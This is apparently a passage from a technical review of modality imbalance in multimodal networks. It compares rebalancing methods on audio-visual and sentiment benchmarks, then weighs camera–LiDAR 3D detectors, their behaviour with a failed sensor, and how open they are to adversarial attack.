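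Fan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *PMR*, argue that the shared error affects not only the size of each encoder's gradient but also its direction, which becomes a poor one. They compared the actual gradient with the one each encoder would get from its own loss. The angle between the two grew during training, though it stayed below 90 degrees. Amplifying the weaker encoder's gradient would therefore move it faster in a poor direction. When Fan and colleagues tried this on CREMA-D, it helped only slightly, and less than OGM-GE did.

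PMR instead gives the slower branch its own target. For each class, it averages the branch's features over some of the training examples to get a prototype. It then measures how far a new example's features lie from each prototype and converts the distances d into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(−d_k) / Σ exp(−d_j)

If the correct prototype is at distance 1 and two others are at distances 2 and 3, the correct class gets a probability of 0.67. The extra loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, or 0.41. This loss depends on one branch alone, so it keeps pulling that branch's features towards the correct prototype even when the other branch already determines the prediction.

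To weight the slower branch's extra loss, PMR takes the ratio of the two branches' confidence, subtracts 1, caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a constant. With a ratio of 1.6 and a constant of 1, the weight is 0.6. In the first few epochs, PMR also slows the stronger branch by rewarding it for less certain predictions. This slowing seems to matter little, since removing it lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 60.3% on CREMA-D and raised it from 67.1% to 67.2% on AVE, a dataset of audio-visual events.

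On the handwritten digits with a misleading colour cue, PMR also raised accuracy from 58.4% to 77.2%. But a network given only the grey images scored 99.3%, so the joint network still relied far too much on colour.

Du and colleagues strengthen the branches by distillation, as Liu and colleagues later did for the camera branches of driving networks. Du's method, Uni-Modal Teacher (UMT), gives each branch a teacher trained on that modality alone and doesn't deliberately slow any branch's training. However, it requires training the extra teachers, and they can't transfer paired features, which predict the label only in combination.

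### Alternating, resetting and combining goals

Xu and colleagues describe several methods that change the order or direction of training updates. Multimodal Learning with Alternating Unimodal Adaptation (MLA) trains the encoders in turn, which limits interference between them. This strengthens the weaker branch, since it no longer has to learn from whatever error the stronger one leaves. ReconBoost also alternates between branches and adds a term that encourages each one to correct the others' errors.

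Diagnosing & Re-learning, the resetting method, moves each branch's encoder back towards fresh starting weights during training, by a different amount for each branch. This mainly slows the stronger branch by removing its early lead. A partial reset can also remove noise that a weak branch has memorised.

MMPareto keeps a separate loss for each branch and seeks an update that lowers all the losses. A plain sum of gradients doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the fused loss has the gradient (3, 0) and the visual loss has (−1, 1). A descent step along their sum, (2, 1), lowers the fused loss but raises the visual loss, because (2, 1) and (−1, 1) point more than 90 degrees apart. The standard Pareto method instead uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are about 0.29 and 0.71, and the average is (0.18, 0.71), which lowers both losses equally. MMPareto builds on this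 method to strengthen the weak branch and protect it from updates that would improve the fused output but harm that branch.

Fernando and colleagues give priority to whichever branch is furthest from its own potential. Their method, MIMO, minimises

fused loss + λ × max over branches (branch loss − lowest loss that branch could reach)

If the audio loss is 0.9 and could reach 0.8, while the visual loss is 1.9 and could reach 1.2, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.7. The penalty then strengthens the weaker visual branch by training it alone until its gap is no longer the largest, while the audio branch learns from the fused loss. Fernando and colleagues report that their balancing step takes as little as one-twentieth of the computing time of those in strong competing methods.

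### Seventeen methods on seven datasets

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because their baselines differ, as they do on CREMA-D. Xu and colleagues therefore tested 17 methods on seven datasets, using the same encoders, optimiser and number of epochs for every method on a given dataset. They measured accuracy, the imbalance between the modalities' Shapley values, and the number of arithmetic operations needed for training. The table shows accuracy for some of the methods. One of the datasets in the table, CMU-MOSEI, contains clips of people expressing opinions, with text, sound and video.

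| Training | Main effect | Kinetics-Sounds | CREMA-D | UCF101 | CMU-MOSEI | VGG-Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input | – | 55.06 | 59.38 | 78.60 | 80.58 | 41.27 |
| Joint training | – | 65.63 | 65.50 | 81.80 | 78.99 | 48.08 |
| OGM | slows strong branch | 67.04 | 67.76 | 82.07 | 80.45 | 48.25 |
| Resetting | mainly slows strong branch | 65.92 | 71.02 | 82.87 | 78.65 | 48.12 |
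| PMR | mainly strengthens weak branch | 67.11 | 67.19 | 81.93 | 79.88 | 50.38 |
| Gradient Blending | strengthens weak branch | 68.82 | 71.59 | 85.01 | 79.64 | 51.41 |
| UMT | strengthens both | 68.60 | 67.47 | 84.18 | 80.73 | 51.58 |
| MLA | strengthens weak branch | 69.05 | 72.30 | 85.38 | 78.65 | 49.99 |
| MMPareto | strengthens weak branch | 74.55 | 79.97 | 85.30 | 81.18 | 49.35 |

Across all methods and datasets, rebalancing beat plain joint training in 110 of 116 comparisons. Many of these gains are under one point, and the published tables omit the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how many would remain with a different random seed. But chance alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided count.

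Strengthening a branch generally worked better than slowing one. MMPareto beat OGM on all seven datasets, while Gradient Blending and UMT each beat it on six. PMR was an exception and did about as well as OGM. No method was best on every dataset, though MMPareto came first on three.

CMU-MOSEI is a warning against judging a method only by its gain over joint training. A network with only the text scored 80.58%, above joint training with all three inputs, and just three of the 16 methods tested there beat it. (MLA and resetting have identical accuracy and F1 scores on this dataset, so one of the entries may be a copying error.)

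Xu and colleagues conclude that changing the loss works less well when the modalities are already fairly balanced. Their evidence is weak, because on BalancedAV, the most balanced dataset, methods that change the loss averaged 74.23% and methods that change the gradients or updates averaged 74.33%.

The difference in computation is clearer. Methods that change the gradients or updates needed about 17 × 10¹³ operations on average, twice as many as methods that change the loss. But the first group is so mixed that its average is a poor guide to any one method. OGM only computes a ratio and scales some gradients, so more elaborate methods probably account for most of the group's operations.

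### Harm to the dominant branch

Total accuracy can hide a trade in which one branch improves and the other gets worse. Shen, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *AIM*, measured the branches separately:

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds audio (%) | Kinetics-Sounds visual (%) | CREMA-D visual (%) | CREMA-D audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 60.44 | 37.78 | 68.15 | 63.17 |
| Joint training | 58.61 | 30.42 | 66.59 | 58.72 |
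| OGM-GE | 55.83 | 34.55 | 65.73 | 60.32 |
| PMR | 57.63 | 33.14 | 67.83 | 59.02 |
| MLA | 57.84 | 34.31 | 67.49 | 61.26 |
| AIM | 63.16 | 37.27 | 69.21 | 63.03 |

The stronger branch is the visual one on CREMA-D and the audio one on Kinetics-Sounds. On Kinetics-Sounds, OGM-GE, PMR and MLA all improve the weaker branch but leave the stronger one worse than ordinary joint training does. OGM-GE changes both branches the most, raising vision by 4.1 points and lowering audio by 2.8. On CREMA-D, only OGM-GE harms the stronger branch, so Shen and colleagues overstate the problem in calling it a general fault of existing methods. The harm is still a concern for anyone who wants a backup sensor, because rebalancing can weaken the branch that was working well.

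Shen and colleagues criticize treating a whole branch as strong or weak. A strong branch contains some layers and weights that have learned little, and slowing the whole branch holds these back too. Their method, AIM (Adaptive Intra-Network Modulation), divides each encoder into four blocks from shallow to deep. For each block, a small network learns to select poorly performing weights and builds an auxiliary block from them. AIM trains the original and auxiliary blocks together and gives each a share of the loss proportional to exp(−s), where s is its performance score.

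Suppose the original audio block scores 0.8 and its auxiliary block 0.4, while the original and auxiliary visual blocks score 0.5 and 0.3. The shares are then 0.18 and 0.27 for audio and 0.25 and 0.30 for vision. The original audio block gets the least training, but the auxiliary audio block, which contains the branch's neglected weights, gets more than the original visual block. AIM also emphasizes the depths where the two modalities' scores differ most. It scores the blocks against separate prototypes at each depth, because a shallow layer can't be expected to separate the classes as well as the final one.

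AIM raised total accuracy from 67.5% to 81.3% on CREMA-D and from 65.0% to 72.4% on Kinetics-Sounds, slightly above MLA on both. It strengthens the weak branch and avoids much of the harm to the strong one. Training may take a lot of computing resources. Shen and colleagues describe a full connection from all the weights of a layer to 512 numbers. The largest layers of an 18-layer ResNet have about 2.4 million weights each, so this would take roughly 1.2 billion connections per layer.

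Which modality dominates also depends on the set-up. On CREMA-D, Shen and colleagues found that vision alone beat audio alone by 5 points, but Peng and colleagues found that audio beat vision by almost 11. Fan and colleagues, who gave the network three frames per clip instead of one, also found vision stronger. A method that fixes in advance which branch to slow could easily slow the wrong one.

### The dispute over sentiment analysis

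Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) challenge these methods most directly in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*. They tested OGM, PMR, ReconBoost and AGM, which scales gradients using an estimate of each branch's contribution. The task was to judge speakers' sentiment in two collections, CMU-MOSI and the larger CMU-MOSEI, with three and seven possible answers. They tuned the learning rate for every method and averaged the results over five random starts.

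| Training | Audio and video, MOSI (%) | Audio and video, MOSEI (%) | Text and video, MOSI (%) | Text and video, MOSEI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 54.93 | 32.55 | 74.35 | 43.99 |
| OGM | 53.30 | 32.67 | 75.04 | 44.15 |
| OGM-GE | 52.48 | 32.40 | 73.50 | 43.58 |
| AGM | 53.73 | 32.71 | 74.61 | 44.15 |
| PMR | 51.52 | 32.44 | 75.51 | 44.29 |
| ReconBoost | 47.29 | 33.14 | 74.79 | 44.78 |
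| Separate pretraining, then joint | 51.46 | 32.55 | 75.72 | 45.22 |

No rebalancing method beat joint training in every column. With text and video, training each branch alone before training them together gave the best result on both datasets. ReconBoost's gains depended on the optimiser. On CMU-MOSEI with text and video, it raised accuracy from 43.99% to 44.78% with Adam but lowered it from 44.46% to 44.37% with SGD.

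The choice of optimiser also affects results. When Fan and colleagues replaced SGD with Adam on CREMA-D, plain joint training rose from 53.2% to 59.8%, which is most of the gain that PMR achieved with SGD. Yet Peng and colleagues found Adam slightly worse than SGD on the same dataset. Tuning the new method carefully while leaving the baseline at standard settings could easily produce a gain of several points.

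Kaffeza and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, arguing that OGM, AGM and PMR wrongly use how quickly a branch fits the training data as a measure of how much it contributes to correct predictions. A branch that has memorised its training clips looks confident and therefore strong, regardless of how much it contributes on new clips. They compare this to early audio-visual speech recognition, where researchers found that likelihoods did not reliably indicate which stream to trust.

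This criticism is convincing, but one of their own experiments complicates it. They also calculated the ratios on held-out clips, which should reveal memorisation. The estimates became more stable and AGM balanced text and video better, but accuracy still didn't improve consistently. The held-out sets may have been too small, at 100 clips for MOSI and 200 for MOSEI, or better balance may not help accuracy much on this task.

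There are other reasons not to generalise too far from these results. The encoders were small networks trained on features already extracted by existing tools, so they had less to learn than a video encoder trained from scratch. Audio and video may also add little information about sentiment to the text. When text clearly dominated video, the setting these methods are meant for, OGM, AGM, PMR and ReconBoost all beat joint training on both datasets, but only by 0.16 to 1.16 points. Kaffeza and colleagues suggest that these gains may lie within the variation between random starts. The study gives good reason to doubt that these methods bring large benefits in sentiment analysis, but it doesn't refute the larger gains on action and emotion clips, which need a similar test with tuned baselines and repeated runs.

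### Whether equal use is the right goal

Perfect balance between modalities could be the wrong goal. OGM-GE and PMR compare the two branches with each other and stop intervening only when both are equally confident. Suppose a dataset's audio can support an average confidence of 0.6 and its images only 0.3, however well the network learns them. Once both branches reach these limits, the ratio of their confidences is 2, and OGM-GE still cuts the audio gradients to 24% of their size because it cannot distinguish a neglected modality from an uninformative one.

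Xu and colleagues found evidence that too much balance reduces accuracy. They varied the settings of AGM and Gradient Blending on CREMA-D and recorded both imbalance and accuracy. Accuracy rose at first as imbalance fell, but the most balanced networks were less accurate than moderately balanced ones, and some did worse than plain joint training. A plausible explanation is that modalities contain different amounts of information, so forcing them to contribute equally means neglecting the more informative one. The published curves cover only two methods on one dataset.

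Defenders of rebalancing can reply that few of them want modalities to be used equally. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that modalities usually don't contribute equally, even after OGM-GE. Xu and colleagues recommend a "relative" balance, in which the better modality still counts for more. This only partly answers the objection, because engineers must still find the right degree of balance by trial and error.

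A better reply is to compare each branch with what it could achieve alone. MIMO does this explicitly, with a penalty that falls to zero when every branch has reached its own lowest loss, even if one is still far better than another. UMT uses its teachers to set a similar target. By this standard, a camera branch that is as good as a camera-only network needs no correction, even if the detector relies mostly on LiDAR.

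A network can have two excellent branches and still miss paired features. A method that only brings each branch up to its single-input standard does not specifically train the network to learn these features. The fused loss has to do that, so a method that reduces its influence too much could make the network worse even while improving both branches.

### What clean clips leave untested

Most of these trials test a network on undisturbed clips, with every input present. Calculating the Shapley index also requires results with a modality masked. Neither approach measures resistance to false evidence. Gradient Blending, for example, had high clean accuracy on UCF101 but was still vulnerable to the attacks by Yang and colleagues.

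Peng et al. and Fan et al. both split CREMA-D at random, which almost certainly puts the same actors in the training and test sets. Burenko and Vetrov found this flaw in other work on the dataset. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from recognising the actors.

A 3D detector would also need modified versions of some of these methods. OGM-GE calculates its ratio by splitting the final scores into one part per branch, which is impossible when several nonlinear layers follow the fusion step, as in BEVFusion. PMR avoids that problem by using only the branches' features, but it requires one class per example, and a driving scene may contain dozens of objects. An engineer could build prototypes for individual objects instead, but these would still train the camera branch only to tell a car from a pedestrian, when it also has to learn how far away they are.

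## Trials of remedies in camera–LiDAR networks

Researchers trying to reduce a 3D detector's dependence on LiDAR have mostly redesigned the network or withheld one sensor during training, rather than scaling gradients as OGM-GE does. Their papers often merge the aims of learning more from the camera, tolerating a missing sensor, and resisting an attacker. A remedy can achieve one without the others. For example, a car that switched to a separate camera-only detector whenever its LiDAR failed would tolerate the failure, but its fusion network would have learned nothing more from the images and would be just as vulnerable to a printed adversarial patch.

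### Why detectors fail without LiDAR

BEVFusion-MIT detects almost nothing without LiDAR. Its mAP was 0.0 in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) and 0.2 in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (Cha, Joo and colleagues, 2024).

The probes in *UBD-Bench* suggest that this happens because joint training leaves the camera features poor and the original head can't use even the information they still contain. A good remedy has to improve the camera features and train the head to work from them alone.

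### Modality dropout

Modality dropout tackles both faults by making the network practise with one sensor missing. Wang, Caesar and colleagues, in *UniBEV*, apply it in each training step as follows:

1. Compute the BEV features for the camera and the LiDAR.
2. With probability 0.5, keep both sets.
3. Otherwise discard one set, choosing between the sensors at random.
4. Predict boxes from whatever is left, calculate the usual loss and update the weights.

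The network trains on both sensors in half the steps, on the camera alone in a quarter, and on LiDAR alone in the remaining quarter. When the LiDAR features are missing, the LiDAR branch can't reduce the error, so the camera branch learns from the full error.

Wang and colleagues also varied how often each sensor appeared alone, while keeping both sensors in half of all steps:

| Single-sensor steps, LiDAR / camera (%) | mAP with both | LiDAR only | Camera only |
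|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| 25 / 75 | 64.0 | 57.8 | 35.8 |
| 50 / 50 | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| 75 / 25 | 63.8 | 58.3 | 33.2 |
| 100 / 0 | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |

The detector can work from LiDAR alone without being trained to do so, but it needs camera-only training to work from the camera alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary fusion training already teaches the network to use LiDAR, because the network relies mostly on that sensor. A little camera-only training is enough to help, as using the camera alone in an eighth of all training steps raises the camera-only score from 3.0 to 33.2. One likely reason is that the image backbone started with weights from a camera-only 3D detector, so it may already have had good features that the head had not learned to use.

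It is harder to say what dropout costs in clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues report no version of UniBEV trained without it. Zhang, Wang and Zuo did make the comparison for BEVFusion-MIT, and also tested the detector with their own remedy, Grace-BEV, which includes dropout:

| Training | mAP with both | LiDAR removed | Camera removed | LiDAR cut from 32 beams to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 41.2 |
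| Dropout only | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 | 18.1 |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 | 46.9 |

Dropout alone lowered the score by almost 11 points on clean data and by 12 points without cameras, even though it had trained the detector to work without cameras. This suggests that something else went wrong in that run, such as too little training, and that dropout normally lowers the clean score by less. CMT, an attention-based detector, trains on the same mixture of inputs and still scores about 70 mAP on clean data.

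Without LiDAR, the dropout-only detector scored 12.1 mAP, close to the score of a new head using the jointly trained camera features in *UBD-Bench*. Dropout may have adapted the head to missing LiDAR without improving the camera features much, but the two experiments used different training, so the similar scores could be a coincidence.

Dropout can also make a network rely too much on the sensor that is never dropped. Zhang and colleagues trained Grace-BEV without LiDAR in half of all steps but never without cameras. When the cameras failed, it scored 34.8 mAP, 21 points below the standard BEVFusion-MIT. Reducing dependence on LiDAR too aggressively could therefore make the camera a new single point of failure, and the camera is usually the easier sensor to attack from outside the car.

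A lower dropout rate may be enough. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector that was trained with a dropout rate of 0.15 and keeps 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR.

### Making one head work with either sensor

Wang and colleagues argue that the camera and LiDAR maps in BEVFusion are hard to align because the two branches build them differently. UniBEV therefore builds both maps the same way, starting from one grid of learned queries that both sensors share. For each grid cell, it takes several 3D points at different heights, finds where they fall in the camera images or the LiDAR features, and uses attention to collect information around those places.

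UniBEV then takes a weighted average of the two maps, with a separate pair of weights for each feature channel. If a channel's weights are 0.4 for the camera and 0.6 for LiDAR, the camera's weight becomes 1 when the LiDAR is missing, so the head still receives a complete map. A detector that stacks its features, as BEVFusion does, would have to fill the missing half with zeros.

Weighted averaging helps only slightly. With the camera alone, UniBEV scored 35.0 mAP using the weighted average and 34.4 when it stacked the features instead. BEVFusion scored 22.6 after training with the same dropout, but much of this gap may come from UniBEV's better camera design. Trained only on images, UniBEV's camera branch scored 36.9, compared with 28.1 for a detector that estimates depth the way BEVFusion does.

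MEFormer, the detector that Cha and colleagues built from CMT, trains one decoder (the part that turns features into boxes) on three versions of each scene: camera features, LiDAR features and both together. The decoder predicts boxes from each version separately, and training minimises the sum of the three losses. Gradient Blending also uses separate losses, but in MEFormer all three tasks share the decoder's weights. In every training step, the decoder has to find objects from camera features alone, however well it does with LiDAR.

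MEFormer then combines the three sets of boxes. Each fused box collects information from the others through attention, and a learned term based on the distance between box centres keeps unrelated objects from influencing each other. For example, if the term subtracts 1 per metre from the attention score, and two otherwise equally relevant boxes have centres 0.5 and 3 metres from the fused box, the nearer one gets about 92% of the weight.

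The shared decoder accounts for most of the improvement, raising CMT's clean score from 70.3 to 71.3 mAP. Combining the boxes added another 0.2. The full detector gained more in rain, where the score rose from 70.5 to 72.2. Rain weakens LiDAR data, so this suggests that MEFormer makes better use of images even when both sensors are working. But for objects more than 30 metres away, where laser points are sparse, it gained only 1.1 points, about the same as its overall gain.

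### Building on a camera detector

Another approach is to add LiDAR to a detector that already works without it. *LiteFusion* does this with BEVFormer, a camera-only detector. LiteFusion projects the laser points into the images as a depth map and onto the ground as a simple grid, then feeds this information into the detector at several stages. It has no separate network for extracting LiDAR features and adds only 1.1% more parameters.

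The base version of LiteFusion scores 62.3 mAP with both sensors and 36.1 without LiDAR. BEVFormer itself scores 41.9 from images alone, so training with LiDAR made the detector almost six points worse without it. A larger version of LiteFusion scores 67.8 with both sensors and 39.2 without LiDAR. The design probably makes the camera indispensable because the LiDAR data only supplement the image features, though the paper describes the design as balanced.

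Grace-BEV keeps a separate LiDAR branch and gives the images two paths onto the map. Path A uses LiDAR measurements to place the image features, while path B estimates their positions from the images alone. A small network called a router summarises the LiDAR features by their average and maximum values and calculates a number α between 0 and 1. The combined image features are

α × (features from path A) + (1 − α) × (features from path B)

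A fusion block stacks the camera and LiDAR features and multiplies every value by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The gate can suppress parts of either sensor's features before they reach the detection head.

The training has three phases. The first trains path B without LiDAR, starting from a camera-only detector. The second freezes the feature extractors and trains the router and fusion block with modality dropout. The third trains everything together at a very low learning rate, again with dropout.

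The order of training seems to matter a lot. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network at once, it scored 41.6 mAP on clean data and 4.8 without LiDAR, compared with 68.3 and 32.8 for the three-phase version. However, 41.6 is far below the standard detector's 66.9, so the single-phase network may have needed longer training rather than separate phases.

Grace-BEV also improved detection by 1 to 7 points under simulated fog, snow, rain, glare and darkness, at every severity and in all three detectors that Zhang and colleagues adapted. It slowed BEVFusion-MIT by only about 0.05 milliseconds per frame.

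### Weighting sensors by reliability

*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) presents ReliFusion, a detector that multiplies each sensor's contribution to the fused features by a reliability score between 0 and 1. ReliFusion first learns to produce similar summaries of camera and LiDAR data from the same scene, and dissimilar ones for corrupted pairs. It then computes each sensor's score from that sensor's summary.

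ReliFusion scores 70.6 mAP on clean data and 24.6 with no LiDAR points. When the LiDAR points cover only the half of the scene in front of the car, it scores 52.4, against 46.4 for a version of BEVFusion. Losing the front camera lowers its score only to 68.3, and losing every camera except the front one lowers it to 65.9.

The reliability scores account for a fairly small part of this robustness, and better use of the images accounts for much more. Without any of its three main additions, the detector scored 5.1 mAP with no LiDAR. Combining images from different cameras and moments raised the score to 17.2, a new attention-based fusion step raised it to 20.4, and the reliability module raised it to 24.6.

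Several other designs adapt to sensor quality. *SARFusion* sends each candidate object to a camera, LiDAR or fusion branch, based on reliability estimates for the whole scene and for that object. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module to BEVFusion to handle missing or corrupted inputs.

### Better camera features or only a backup

A high score without LiDAR doesn't prove that joint training has taught the camera branch more. It may just have preserved what the branch already knew. Comparing the score with that of a similar camera-only detector helps to distinguish the two:

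| Detector | mAP with both | LiDAR removed | Similar camera-only detector | Camera removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 58.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 42.5 | 40.6 | 63.6 |
| LiteFusion, base version | 62.3 | 36.1 | 41.9 | – |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 63.6 |
| ReliFusion | 70.6 | 24.6 | – | – |

Scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the detectors use different image networks, resolutions and training. MEFormer's single-sensor scores also leave out the step that combines boxes.

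MEFormer is the only detector here that clearly outperforms its camera-only counterpart when run without LiDAR. Its camera-only training task can't fully explain this, because the counterpart was trained on that task too. Sharing a decoder with LiDAR may have helped MEFormer learn to judge positions from images, which would mean it actually learned more from the camera.

Grace-BEV almost exactly matches the camera-only detector from its first training phase. It is therefore a good backup, but joint training shows little sign of having improved the camera features. Its clean score still rose by 1.4 points, so the full detector may be using its existing features better.

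The distillation experiments in *UBD-Bench* came closer to testing the features themselves by fitting a new head to each branch. Nobody seems to have done the same for these five detectors, so it is hard to know whether a low score without LiDAR comes from poor camera features or from a head that uses them badly.

### Missing data and false data

When a LiDAR fails completely, the detector receives an empty point cloud. This input is the same every time, so engineers can easily include it in training. An attacked sensor still delivers a normal amount of data, most of which may be genuine. Training only with missing sensors does not train a network to rely less on a complete but misleading image.

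A network's confidence in an input can be a poor guide to that input's quality, so a gate that relies on confidence can fail even when an input is missing. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) includes a test of a system that combined text and tabular data from Reddit. When the text was missing, weighting each input by confidence gave an error rate of 0.450, no better than ordinary fusion, because the network remained confident in the degraded input. Weighting the inputs by estimated competence reduced the error to 0.309, but raised the error on clean data from 0.227 to 0.254. The test did not involve a driving system or an attack.

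Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, that attacked sensors can produce wrong outputs with high confidence. They tested five camera–radar networks by disturbing one sensor at a time. Blurring or distorting the images severely reduced performance, but adding false radar targets had little effect. At the strongest setting, the false targets lowered one detector's score from 57.5 to 53.7 mAP and another's from 38.0 to 37.2.

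Part of the explanation is that these networks often discard radar points that disagree with the camera. This protects them from false radar data but not from camera errors. Zhou and colleagues propose checking both sensors for reliability, and note that a disagreement alone isn't enough to identify the faulty one. They suggest comparing each sensor's data with a prediction from earlier frames, but haven't tested this defence.

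### How a gate can help an attacker

A learned gate calculates its fusion weights from the inputs, so an attacker may be able to change both the features and the weights on them, whereas a fixed weight stays the same during an attack.

Suppose a gate scores the camera's reliability at 0 and LiDAR's at 1.4, and a softmax converts these scores into weights of about 0.2 and 0.8. An attacker who can raise the camera's score to 2.4 increases its weight to 0.73. False evidence in the image then has more than three times the influence it would have with fixed weights. An attacker who knows the network can do this by searching for an image that increases both the detection error and the camera's score.

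Learned gates can be unreliable even without an attacker. According to *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019), the weights in an earlier design called NetGated were unstable and often did not reflect each sensor's importance. The network sometimes did worse than one without a gate.

How much an attacker could gain depends on the gate's design. ReliFusion calculates each sensor's score from that sensor's own summary, so a patch in the image can't directly lower the LiDAR's score. But the patch might leave the camera's score high, because ReliFusion was trained to recognise ordinary corruption and a patch may look different.

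Grace-BEV's router has a different weakness. It uses only LiDAR features, so a patch in the image can't change α, but the router can't react to the patch either. Both paths process the same images, so false evidence from the patch could reach the fusion block whichever path the router favours. False laser points might change α more, since α tends to rise with point density. Zhang and colleagues caution that α isn't a calibrated estimate of LiDAR reliability.

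Cao and colleagues' reliability map should be harder to manipulate through the camera, because it depends on location and laser-point density rather than on how convincing the image looks. However, the small layer that uses the map also takes the camera features as input, so an attacker could still influence the final weights.

Gates may still work under attack. The defence against single-source adversaries by Yang, Lin and colleagues also reweights the inputs and worked well, but they trained it on attacked examples and it had a third input for comparison. Training on attacks could help the gates in camera–LiDAR detectors too, though adversarial training on one sensor has sometimes made the other more vulnerable.

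### The missing attack trials

A search of preprints found no trial of an attack designed against a rebalanced camera–LiDAR detector, including the five compared above. Such a trial may exist elsewhere, but studies of attacks on any kind of sensor fusion are fairly rare. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars and found that only a few targeted sensor fusion.

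Zhang and colleagues delayed the data from one sensor by one to three frames, much as the DejaVu attack does, and Grace-BEV scored higher than the standard BEVFusion-MIT at every delay. This is encouraging, but they designed the test to study faulty timing. The delayed data were also genuine, so we can infer little from the result about patches or other optimised attacks.

Attackers can also disturb both sensors at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 3D-printed object that fooled the camera and the LiDAR together. Khan and colleagues simulated a similar attack that combined an infrared laser with false LiDAR points to create objects that weren't there. Better balance between the sensors would help little if both supplied the same false evidence, and a gate that checks for disagreement between them might not detect the attack.

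*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021) provides some indirect evidence of what could happen when a detector makes more use of its camera. It compares EPNet with PointRCNN, a similar detector that uses only LiDAR. Adding image features made EPNet more accurate. An attack on the LiDAR data alone succeeded against EPNet 5.9% of the time, compared with 32.3% in an earlier attack on PointRCNN. But when the attacker also altered the images, the success rate against EPNet rose to 63.2%.

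The two studies may have used different attack settings, and EPNet added a camera rather than making better use of an existing one. But the results suggest that rebalancing could protect a detector against LiDAR attacks while making camera attacks more effective. To test this, researchers would need to attack each sensor of the same detector before and after rebalancing, using attacks that account for any gate, and compare the results with tests in which each sensor is blank.
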